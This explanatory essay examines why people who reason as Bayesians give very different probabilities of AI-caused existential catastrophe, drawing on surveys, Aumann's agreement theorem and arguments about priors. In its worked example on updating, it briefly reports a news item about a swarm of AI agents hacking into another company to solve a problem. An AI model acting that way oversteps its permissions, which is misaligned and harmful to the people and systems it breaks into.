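# Why people who reason as Bayesians reach different conclusions about AI existential risk

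## What is a Bayesian estimate of AI risk, and how far apart are the estimates?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Researchers, company heads and forecasters now often give their estimate of its probability as a single percentage. People commonly call this percentage "p(doom)" or, more soberly, "AI risk".

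Estimates of AI existential risk run from practically zero to above 99%. This range is surprising because many of the people giving these estimates, at both the high and low ends, describe themselves as Bayesians. They hold that one should start from a reasonable probability and revise it, whenever new evidence comes in, by a fixed rule that goes back to the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes. Although they share this rule and have roughly the same evidence available, some expect AI to kill nearly everyone and others think the chance is too small to plan around.

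### Credence, odds and Bayes' rule

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 10% would consider nine-to-one odds against rain a fair bet. Credences about AI work the same way, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count, and nobody could collect on a bet that one will happen. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) define p(doom) as a subjective probability and note that there is no standard method for calculating it.

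The credence a person holds before taking a piece of evidence into account is her prior, and the one she holds afterwards is her posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation: 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. In that form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

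The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a woman's prior probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe this century is 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then reads in the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that a swarm of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company over the summer to solve a problem. To update her estimate, she considers how probable such an incident was by now if the catastrophe will happen, and how probable it was if it won't. Say she answers 60% and 20%. The likelihood ratio is 3, so her odds rise to 3 to 9 and her posterior probability is 25%. The 60% and 20% are invented, and the result depends on them. A man with the same prior who thinks such an incident was equally probable either way has a likelihood ratio of 1 and stays at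 10%.

A Bayesian's credences must be coherent, which means that they obey the laws of probability. Her credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 100%, and she cannot give a claim a higher credence than a broader claim that follows from it. For example, her credence in extinction by 2050 cannot exceed her credence in extinction by 2100, and her credence in extinction cannot exceed her credence in "extinction or permanent loss of control". The usual argument for coherence is that a bookmaker can sell an incoherent person a set of bets that each look fair to her but together lose her money whatever happens.

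She also commits to updating. When the evidence arrives, her new credence in the claim must equal the credence she previously gave the claim on the supposition of that evidence, so she can't wait until she sees the evidence to decide what it means.

Bayes' rule requires a prior and two likelihoods for each piece of evidence, but coherence alone doesn't determine any of them. The only priors that cause trouble within the rule itself are exactly 0% and exactly 100%, because no finite likelihood ratio can shift them. Two people can both be coherent and calculate correctly, yet one can estimate the risk at 0.1% and the other at 90%.

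### Estimates by named people

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control a superintelligent system, gives the highest individual estimate in Grey and Segerie's list, 99.9%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first to write about the problem at length, gives above 95%, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gives above 80%. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, gives 46%. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gives 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives 10–25%. The lowest estimates are from Yann LeCun, also a deep-learning pioneer, at below 0.01%, and the investor Marc Andreessen, at 0%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) has a table with much the same range.

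These lists are somewhat suspect because both pairs of authors took their numbers second-hand, largely from a collection kept by the campaign group PauseAI, and the numbers don't always agree. Growiec and Prettner list Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, at 50%, while Grey and Segerie list him at 10–20%. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that he told the BBC a 10% chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable to him. He may have changed his mind or answered three different questions, but we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

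The inconsistency in LeCun's entry is smaller but matters more to a Bayesian. Growiec and Prettner give him "a confident 0%" in their text and below 0.01% in their table. These mean much the same in conversation, but under Bayes' rule a credence of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, while a credence of 0.01% is odds of 1 to 9,999, which fourteen doublings would raise past 50%.

New personal estimates appeared in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want), put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, the L.A. Times reported. The article's opening summary gives the period as "this decade" instead, which shortens it from ten years to about four. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance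 of extinction at at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. He was speaking in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, described by the Czech site SMARTmania in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not a representative sample.

Two more estimates come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put extinction at about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming that governments don't regulate and companies don't coordinate a slowdown. Because Williams's figure depends on that assumption, his overall estimate could be well below Irving's if he also thinks regulation is very likely.

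### What the surveys find

Surveys have the advantage that the wording of each question is on record. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation that polls people who have published at leading AI venues. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 2,778 researchers took part in the October 2023 round. In one version of the extinction question, 1,321 of them were asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the same figures and question wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on that round, reports that between 38% and 51% of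 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The Hungarian outlet Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% on the same general question. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The median doubled, while the mean rose by two points. The doubling probably overstates the change, because people like round numbers and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when answers have shifted only slightly.

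The researchers in that round disagreed widely, even though they all published in one field. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of their estimates as 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of them put the risk at 1% or lower and another quarter put it at 25% or higher.

The AI Impacts survey had a low response rate. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%, of which it kept 1,580. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts took its names. The data were more than eighteen months old when published. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to an earlier round because the framing of the question promotes the idea of an existential threat. AI Impacts' *FAQ* attributes much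 of the criticism to misunderstandings of a method it had at first described too briefly. A low response rate could bias the average in either direction, but it is harder to see how it could produce the disagreement among those who did reply.

People who work on the risk for a living give higher numbers. In February 2026, before a small meeting in their field, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%. Most of them had already concluded that the problem deserves their careers, so the median doesn't represent what experts in general believe. Even within this group, estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

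Professional forecasters and a broader set of experts give lower estimates, though for a different question. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts over months or a few years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panelists estimated the probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, under each of two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers; in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's estimates were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 in the slow scenario, and 1%, 5% and 10% in the rapid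 one.

Growiec and Prettner cite the forecasting site Metaculus, where the average forecast in March 2026 was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points. They also pass on the caveat that forecasters on such a site can safely predict survival, since nobody will be around to deduct points if they are wrong.

### How much comes from different questions

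The meaning of a p(doom) depends on at least three things: what counts as doom, by when, and on what assumptions. People who give a p(doom) often state only one of these.

Estimates can differ, first, because they cover different outcomes. Extinction is only part of what AI Impacts asked about, so a coherent person must give it a probability no higher than the whole. How much lower depends on how likely she thinks it is that people survive without any say in the future. In the February 2026 survey, one respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another said that it would not count as disempowerment if human preferences, on reflection, still had a major influence on the future. These two respondents could expect exactly the same events and still give different percentages.

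LEAP's catastrophe is defined by mass death, which is a different outcome, so its probability is not an upper limit on existential risk. A permanent loss of control in which nobody dies would count under AI Impacts' definition but not under LEAP's. LEAP's definition also includes some events that AI Impacts' excludes, such as a catastrophe that kills 15% of humanity and from which the rest recover.

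Some estimates use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They judged that, if business went on as usual, 18 of the 24 had a more than 10% probability of "catastrophic" outcomes within five years. Catastrophic here means roughly more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, whereas a tenth of humanity is over 800 million people. NDTV nevertheless puts this 10% directly after Hinton's 10% for the death of everyone, as an example of a less alarming estimate, so a hurried reader may think both figures are for the same risk.

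Estimates also depend on the deadline. LEAP's rapid scenario rises from 1% by 2030 to 10% by 2100, with the same panel and outcome. Beyond a century, the deadline seems to matter little. Grey and Segerie cite a mean of 14.4% among AI researchers in 2023 for extinction within 100 years, not far below the mean of 16.2% for the AI Impacts wording without a deadline. A commenter under *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* found it far-fetched, though logically possible, that much of the risk lies more than 100 years away, and these means suggest that most researchers agree.

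Assumptions are the part that speakers most easily leave unsaid. Growiec and Prettner make the point with a chain of steps. Transformative AI, able to do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p₁. It takes over the key decisions with probability p₂. Its goals are at odds with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃, and if they are not, they go wrong later and resist correction with probability p₄. Then

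p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are one half, the risk is 19%. If p₁ is 1, p₂ and p₃ are 0.3, and p₄ is 0.5, it is 20%. These estimates would look nearly identical on a list of p(doom)s, but they differ widely on the risk *given that* transformative AI arrives. Dropping p₁ to calculate that risk raises the first estimate to 37.5% and leaves the second at 20%. Growiec and Prettner attach such values to well-known names purely as illustrations, and they warn against attributing them to the people.

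The effect of one such assumption is hard to isolate in practice. The organisers of a public event at Harvard adapted the AI Impacts question and added a parenthesis about AI development going "unimpeded". The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, against 16.2% from the AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists the added word as one possible reason for the difference, along with a self-selected audience, a different population, answers in ranges instead of free numbers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys, so the comparison can't show how much the word contributed.

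The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* fixed the definition in advance when it asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely it is that, before 2050, advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University said 60–80%, others called the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and a third group thought too little is known for any estimate.

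Side by side, the questions look like this:

| Source | Outcome | By when | Condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 round | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Portfolio, on the December 2024 round | The same | No date | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Survey of AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | None | Median 25%, mean 34% |
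| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Adapted from AI Impacts | No date in the original wording | Development "unimpeded" | Mean 50.5% |
| Omni, on the Nordic poll | Extinction or comparable loss of control | 2050 | None | From "low" to 60–80% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP Wave 9 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | Slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 | Expert median 2% (slow), 10% (rapid) |
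| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion lost | 2030 | Business as usual | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

The LEAP figures show roughly how much estimates can vary with the question alone. The median expert's lowest answer is 0.08%, for 2030 with slow progress, and the highest is 10%, for 2100 with rapid progress. In odds, the second is about 139 times the first, although the same panel gave both answers about the same kind of event, and only the date and the assumed speed of progress changed. Two people may therefore barely disagree even if one's unconditional estimate for this decade is far from the other's conditional estimate for the century.

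But differences in the question can't fully explain the spread in estimates. In the December 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, the odds at the upper quartile are 33 times those at the lower quartile. Respondents may have interpreted "disempowerment" differently, and the lack of a deadline also leaves room for different readings. These ambiguities are unlikely to account for a factor of 33, and respondents to the Nordic poll, which fixed both the outcome and the date, disagree just as much.

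### The size of the gap

The clearest comparison comes from a 2023 adversarial collaboration, a project in which people with high and low estimates of AI risk debated each other. Both groups answered the same question about existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median estimate was 20%, and the skeptical group's was 0.12%.

Differences in percentage points are misleading near zero. Estimates of 0.12% and 20% are about twenty points apart, the same as 40% and 60%, but moving between them takes much stronger evidence. To go from 40% to 60%, a Bayesian needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 2.25, meaning it is 2.25 times more probable if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. To go from 0.12% to 20%, a skeptic needs a likelihood ratio of about 208, because the odds must rise from about 1:832 to 1:4, which is 7.7 doublings.

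A medical test with that likelihood ratio would detect 99 of every 100 cases and raise a false alarm in about one healthy person out of 210. Nothing observed so far about AI is obviously as clear-cut as that. The factor could also come from eight separate findings that are each twice as probable on the concerned view. But the ratios multiply to 256 only if each finding is still twice as probable once the earlier ones are taken into account. Eight reports of the same sort of misbehaviour in the same sort of system don't meet that condition. A member of the concerned group would need equally strong evidence in the other direction to get down to 0.12%.

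A compromise between the two groups also looks odd on this scale. The plain average of their medians is about 10%, but if each group moved 3.85 doublings toward the other, they would meet at 1.7%. That would be a fourteenfold increase for the skeptics, while the concerned group would feel that it had lost the argument.

Estimates from well-known figures are even further apart. The odds rise about 190,000-fold, or 17.5 doublings, from LeCun's 0.01% to Yudkowsky's 95%, and about ten million-fold from LeCun's estimate to Yampolskiy's 99.9%. These figures come from interviews and posts with shifting definitions, so they deserve little weight. The 208-fold gap is harder to dismiss, because it comes from answers to the same question. Different assumptions about the pace of AI don't obviously explain it. LEAP's median expert moves from 2% in the slow scenario to 10% in the rapid one, which multiplies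 the odds by 5.4 and would leave a factor of about 38 unexplained. The gap could come from people's starting odds, the evidence they receive, or the likelihoods they assign to that evidence, or from someone not following Bayes' rule.

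## Must two ideal Bayesians agree?

The least troubling explanation for such a gap is that the two groups know different things. But different information can't explain a disagreement between ideal Bayesians who share a prior and know each other's conclusions. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved this in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), and considered the mathematics trivial.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

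According to the theorem, two people will have the same posterior for a claim if they started from the same prior, updated by Bayes' rule and have common knowledge of each other's posteriors. Neither has to know the other's evidence.

A common prior covers much more than the claim itself. It is a full set of credences about every way the world might be, including what each person might observe and what those observations would indicate. Two people with a common prior therefore can't weigh the same piece of evidence differently, because their likelihoods come from that prior.

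Common knowledge is also a strong assumption. A fact is common knowledge between two people only if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. According to Aumann, two people's posteriors become common knowledge if they tell each other the numbers and trust each other.

An example based on one in Aumann's paper shows why knowing the other person's number isn't enough. Someone rolls a fair four-sided die and gets a 1. Ann learns only whether the roll was low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it was a 4. Both estimate the probability that the roll was a 1 or a 4. Ann knows it was 1 or 2, so her answer is one half. Ben knows it was 1, 2 or 3, so his answer is one third.

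Each of them can work out the other's answer. Ann knows that Ben's answer would be one third on either a 1 or a 2, and Ben knows that Ann's would be one half whatever the roll. But these answers aren't common knowledge. Ben thinks the roll might have been a 3, in which case Ann would think it might have been a 4, and that Ben might be certain of the claim. Ben therefore can't be sure that Ann knows his answer, so the theorem doesn't apply and they can disagree.

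The proof uses the same kind of sorting. Ann's information divides the possible rolls into cells, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and she can't tell the rolls within a cell apart. Ben's cells are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. Such a division is called a partition. To find what is common knowledge, we start with Ann's cell for the true roll, add every cell of Ben's that overlaps it, then every cell of Ann's that overlaps the result, and continue until no more rolls are added. The final set, P, consists of whole cells of Ann's and also of whole cells of Ben's. A fact is common knowledge if it is true for every roll in P.

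Now suppose that both posteriors are common knowledge.

1. Ann's posterior must have the same value, q, in every one of her cells inside P. If it had another value in some cell, it would not be common knowledge.
2. In each of those cells, the prior probability that the roll is in the cell and the claim is true equals q times the prior probability of the cell. This is just the definition of a posterior.
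3. Adding up all her cells, the prior probability that the roll is in P and the claim is true equals q times the prior probability of P. So q is the probability of the claim given P.
4. The same steps work for Ben's cells. With the same prior and the same P, his posterior is also the probability of the claim given P, and the two are equal.

In the die example, P is all four rolls, and the claim has a prior probability of one half. Ann's posterior is one half in both of her cells. Ben gives the claim a probability of one third in a cell with probability three quarters, and is certain of it in a cell with probability one quarter, so his posteriors also average to one half. A Bayesian's possible posteriors always average to the prior in this way. If Ben's posterior had been the same in both cells, it would have had to be one half, like Ann's.

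### How exchanging opinions produces agreement

Ann and Ben can move from disagreement to common knowledge of their probabilities by talking. Ann says "one half", and Ben learns nothing from this. Ben says "one third", and now both know that the roll wasn't a 4. If it had been a 3, Ann's probability would now drop to zero. She says "one half" again, so Ben rules out a 3 and raises his probability to one half too.

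In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), the economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that two people with a common prior and finitely many cells in their information partitions will always reach the same posterior if they take turns stating their posteriors and revising them. They also showed that, for any number of steps n, there is a case in which each person repeats the same posterior, different from the other's, for n − 1 steps before the two agree at step n.

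For a claim about AI, suppose that Ann and Ben both start at even odds (50%) for an AI-caused existential catastrophe. Ann has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, so her odds become 4 to 1 and she announces 80%. Ben has independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/2, so his odds become 1 to 2 and he announces 33%. Since Ann knows that Ben started at even odds, she can work out from his 33% that his evidence had a ratio of 1/2. Ben likewise infers Ann's ratio of 4. Each multiplies the starting odds by both ratios:

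1 × 4 × 1/2 = 2

Both arrive at odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, without either describing any evidence. Splitting the difference would have put them at about 57%. *We Can't Disagree Forever*, an online review of the 1982 paper of the same name, contrasts the process that led them to 67% with haggling in a market. Aumann's kind of agreement requires each person to treat the other's number as a clue to what the other has seen.

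The inference is easy here because each number corresponds to exactly one strength of evidence. Aumann gives a harder case, in which two people estimate the chance that a coin of unknown bias will land heads next. Someone who has seen one head in one toss will estimate two thirds, and so will someone who has seen three heads in four tosses. If one person says "two thirds" and the other says "one third", neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, and each may be inclined to give more weight to his own estimate. They will still agree in the end, but they may have to revise their estimates several times.

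Two ideal Bayesians can also agree without having used everything they know between them. In an example from the review, two people each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that the two numbers match. Both say one sixth, whatever they rolled, and exchanging estimates again won't change their answers, although they could find out by showing each other their dice. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found such cases to be rare in a precise mathematical sense. If the dice are even slightly uneven, each person's estimate reveals the roll. An ideal Bayesian can infer evidence from a difference between 16.6% and 16.7%, but people who argue about AI would do better to share their evidence directly.

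### How long the conversation takes

When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson began the work reported in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), he suspected that honest, rational people might fail to agree simply because the conversation would take too long. He found the opposite. For two people with a common prior to come within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it suffices for them to exchange

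1/(δε²)

messages, where each message is a current estimate. To get within ten percentage points of each other nine times out of ten, they need at most 1,000 messages. The number is the same whether they know ten relevant facts or ten million.

The calculations are a much bigger obstacle to agreement than the talking. If it takes 10,000 bits to describe the state of the world, an ideal Bayesian has to maintain credences over 2 to the power of 10,000 possibilities. Aaronson gives a procedure for imitating an ideal Bayesian with limited computing power, and its running time doesn't grow with the number of bits. But the running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and that exponent is on the order of a billion for the tolerances above. He says the procedure is not practical, and real people who argue about AI can't carry out anything like it. His result still means that lack of time to talk is a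 poor explanation for disagreement, and he concludes that we should look again at why priors differ.

Aaronson also describes how conversations between ideal Bayesians would differ from ordinary ones. Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice tells him she puts it at 90%. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's new estimate to be 90% on average, rather than the 10% or 15% she might expect him to move to out of politeness.

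The same holds for Ann and her 80%. Suppose Ben's evidence is the result of a test that comes out reassuring with a probability of 40% if the catastrophe is coming and 80% if it isn't. Ann, who hasn't heard the result, gives a reassuring one a probability of 48%. Ben will combine the result with her 80% and go to 67% if it is reassuring or 92% if it is alarming. Weighted by Ann's probabilities for the two results, these average 80%, so before she hears Ben's reply, she can't expect him to end up below her.

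### The same exchange with different priors

If Ben instead starts at odds of 1 to 99, or 1%, while Ann still starts at even odds and each has the same evidence as before, Ann announces 80% and Ben announces 0.5%. If each knows where the other started, each can still infer the other's likelihood ratio, and both multiply their own starting odds by 2. Ann ends at 67%, while Ben ends at odds of 2 to 99, or 2%.

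Ann and Ben now have the same evidence, interpret it in the same way and have made no mistakes, and they have nothing left to exchange. Ann's odds are still 99 times Ben's. More evidence that they interpret in the same way would move them both in the same direction, and enough of it could bring their percentages close together, but talking to each other can't. But the disagreement has a limit. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the claim that "anything can happen" once theorists drop the common prior, and in this example the priors exactly determine the size of the final disagreement.

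The outcome is even worse if Ann and Ben have different priors and don't know it. Ann assumes that Ben also started at 50%, so she treats his 0.5% as extremely strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1/198, and drops to 2%. Ben assumes that Ann started at 1%, so he treats her 80% as evidence with a ratio of 396 and rises to 67%, which puts him above Ann.

| Ann's and Ben's priors | What each believes about the other's prior | They announce | After one exchange |
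|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | The truth | 80% and 33% | 67% and 67% |
| 50% and 1% | The truth | 80% and 0.5% | 67% and 2% |
| 50% and 1% | That it equals their own | 80% and 0.5% | 2% and 67% |

### Does rationality require a common prior?

Everything so far depends on whether two rational people could have different priors. The economist John Harsanyi argued that they could not, because people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Economists call this the Harsanyi doctrine. Aumann noted that his theorem might count as evidence against it, because some people respect each other's opinions "and nevertheless disagree heartily". He didn't consider this conclusive, since such people may suspect each other of systematic bias.

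In the standard theory of rational choice, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, a person's utilities (how much she values each outcome) and her probabilities are both derived for her individually. Economists readily accept that rational people want different things. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, the economist Stephen Morris (1995) asked why they weren't equally willing to accept that rational people start from different probabilities.

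Morris also used Aumann's theorem to argue against common priors, in a passage that the philosopher Harvey Lederman quotes in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2014). He reasoned that people with common priors could never publicly disagree about anything, but apparently rational people do so all the time, so assuming common priors is bound to miss important features of the world. This is a good reason for an economist not to assume common priors when modelling actual people. It is a weaker reason to think that rationality permits different priors, because the people who disagree may be less rational than they appear.

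In *Most games violate the common priors doctrine* (2010), the economist Yaw Nyarko proves that, among all the combinations of beliefs that players in a game could hold about each other, those consistent with a common prior have measure zero, roughly as a line takes up no area on a page. This doesn't show that rational players are free to have different priors, because if rationality required one particular prior, the rational combinations would be just as rare.

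The main argument on the other side is that evidence supports a claim to some definite degree, so two people with the same total evidence can't both be fully rational if their credences differ. Philosophers call this the Uniqueness Thesis. But nobody has a formula for the correct prior on a question like AI catastrophe, and the thesis is of little practical use to two people who each think their own prior is correct. The rules of coherence don't settle the matter either, so an argument for common priors needs a further principle that both sides could accept.

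### Hanson's argument from the origin of priors

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), the economist Robin Hanson proposed a principle of this kind. It concerns only whether one person's beliefs are consistent with each other. A prior must have come from somewhere, such as genes, upbringing or culture, and Hanson argues that a person's beliefs about where their prior came from limit which priors they can rationally keep. For example, if you learned that your firm conviction that fleas sing came from an experiment that had altered your brain, you would not want to keep it.

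Hanson imagines each person before anyone has received a prior. He calls the person's credences at that point a pre-prior. They cover both the ordinary facts and who will receive which prior, and they may differ from person to person. Hanson adds one condition, which he calls pre-rationality. If a person supposes, in this earlier state, that he will receive prior P and others will receive certain other priors, his credence in any event must equal the one that P gives it.

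The condition requires Ben's pre-prior to put the probability of catastrophe at 1% given that he gets the 1% prior and Ann the 50% prior, and at 50% given that they get each other's priors. The swap multiplies his odds of catastrophe by 99. Ben must therefore hold the strange belief that a swap would have been strong evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, as if the process that gave him his low prior had been sensitive to how dangerous AI really is. If he thinks instead that a swap was equally likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming, his pre-prior must give the same probability in both cases, so his prior and Ann's must be equal.

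He must also believe that Ann's prior had no such connection with the facts, except to the extent that it varied with his own. If Ann keeps her 50%, she must believe the reverse. In a later essay, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson summarises the required belief as "my prior had special origins".

Ordinary accounts of where beliefs come from give people little reason to think their own priors are better than other people's. Hanson's example is a brother and sister who differ because one inherited a gene for optimism and the other a gene for pessimism. Inheritance works the same way for both, and nobody receives the optimistic gene because optimism is warranted. He says much the same about children who pick up attitudes from the adults around them. Some children may be better at extracting information from their surroundings, but that gives them better information, which they could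 in principle share, rather than a better prior.

A critic quoted in *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality* objects that, had he been born in the Dark Ages, he would have assigned probabilities far less rationally. He sees that imagined self as mistaken because of a crazier upbringing, rather than as someone who had updated correctly on being born in the wrong century. Hanson replied that such a person is not pre-rational as he defines the term. He wrote that his main aim was to rule out the claim that people who aren't crazy, and who commonly believe this of each other, can reasonably have different priors.

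The objection shows that pre-rationality is a substantial demand, which a sensible person might refuse. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls Hanson's paper "not clearly right" but worth careful thought, which seems fair. However, the critic's answer to Hanson treats one of the starting points as an error, so someone who wants to say that both sides are rational and merely started in different places can't use it. Hanson's argument also doesn't favour either side about AI. It raises the same difficulty for someone who starts at 1% because of a cheerful temperament as for someone who starts at 50% because of an anxious one, and it doesn't show what probability they should agree on.

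### Common knowledge of what, exactly?

Even with a common prior, two ideal Bayesians may disagree. Lederman shows that Aumann's proof requires more than common knowledge of the posteriors. It must also be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that each updates by Bayes' rule, that each knows what she knows, and that each updates only on truths. If any of this common knowledge is missing, people who share a prior and update correctly can still have different posteriors that are common knowledge.

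His simplest example has six equally likely states, like the rolls of a die. In this case, the roll is a 1 and the claim is that it was even. One person, Evens, learns which pair the roll belongs to (1–2, 3–4 or 5–6). Each pair contains one even number, so Evens gives the claim a probability of one half whatever the roll. Another person, Odds, learns only whether the roll was in the lower or upper half. The lower half contains one even number out of three, so Odds gives the claim one third.

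With equal weights on all six numbers, Odds's posterior would be two thirds for a roll in the upper half, and it would be informative. But in Lederman's example, he would have a different prior for such a roll, one that makes a 5 four times as probable as any other number, so his posterior is one third in every case. Both posteriors are common knowledge, and they differ. On the actual roll, the two have the same prior and have made no mistake. They lack only common knowledge that they share it. Step 3 of the proof fails because it adds up Odds's cells as if the same prior applied in all of them.

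In another of Lederman's examples, two people have common knowledge that they share a prior, but not which prior it is, and they end up with probabilities of two thirds and one half. In yet another, both people update correctly in the actual state, but one would have updated badly in other states, and their probabilities stay at one third and one half. So the possibility of bad reasoning can prevent agreement between two people who reason well. Lederman admits that these examples feel artificial. They prove that such disagreement is possible, but don't show how much real disagreement it explains.

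### Which assumptions fail in the argument about AI

Many people who argue about AI risk publish their estimates and read each other's, which brings them closer to common knowledge of their posteriors than most people who disagree. Some of the published estimates are for different questions, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. But the two groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration answered the same question, so this does little to explain their disagreement.

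The common knowledge that Lederman adds to the list is plainly missing. Hardly anyone can state the prior they had for AI catastrophe before they thought about the subject, so others can't divide it out of their estimate as Ann and Ben do. The two sides also don't generally assume that the other updates correctly, whether or not their suspicions are justified. Aumann mentioned the possibility of such suspicions in 1976.

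We can't check directly whether people's priors differ, but we can test whether they treat each other as Bayesians with a common prior. Imagine that a concerned forecaster tells a skeptic she puts the risk at 20%. If she thinks he is a Bayesian who shares her prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 20% on average. If she expects him to stay below 1%, she has given up at least one of the assumptions, even if she calls him rational.

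The theorem therefore rules out the explanation that both sides are rational, began with the same prior, trust each other and differ only in what they have seen. Suppose an employee of an AI company can't reveal what she has seen there but gives her estimate of the risk. A skeptic who shared her prior and trusted her reasoning would learn a lot from her estimate alone. If it doesn't change his own estimate, her secret evidence can't fully explain their disagreement. He must doubt her prior, her reasoning or her sincerity, or think he already has most of her evidence.

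Of these explanations, only a difference in priors could keep two ideal Bayesians in disagreement after they had shared all their evidence and reasoning. If the concerned and skeptical groups pooled their evidence, agreed on every likelihood ratio and still gave probabilities of 20% and 0.12%, the whole 208-fold gap between their odds would have to come from their priors. By Hanson's argument, each group would then need some reason to think that whatever produced its prior was a better guide to the danger of AI than whatever produced the other group's.

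## Where do different starting probabilities come from?

People usually defend their starting probability for an AI catastrophe by comparing AI to things in the past, by dividing the catastrophe into steps and estimating the probability of each, or by counting the ways an AI's training could turn out. Strictly speaking, many of these estimates are posteriors, because the people making them have already learned a good deal about AI. But they serve as priors when new evidence arrives, such as a new model or a new incident.

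### Past cases that AI might resemble

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a set of past cases a reference class, and no rule determines which one to use. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quote an example from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. In 2015 no country had left the euro, but a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. These events happen at different rates, so each class suggests a different starting probability.

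To compare the classes for AI, we need a way to turn a count into a probability, even when the count is zero. The usual one is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened in s out of n cases, the probability that it happens in the next case is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

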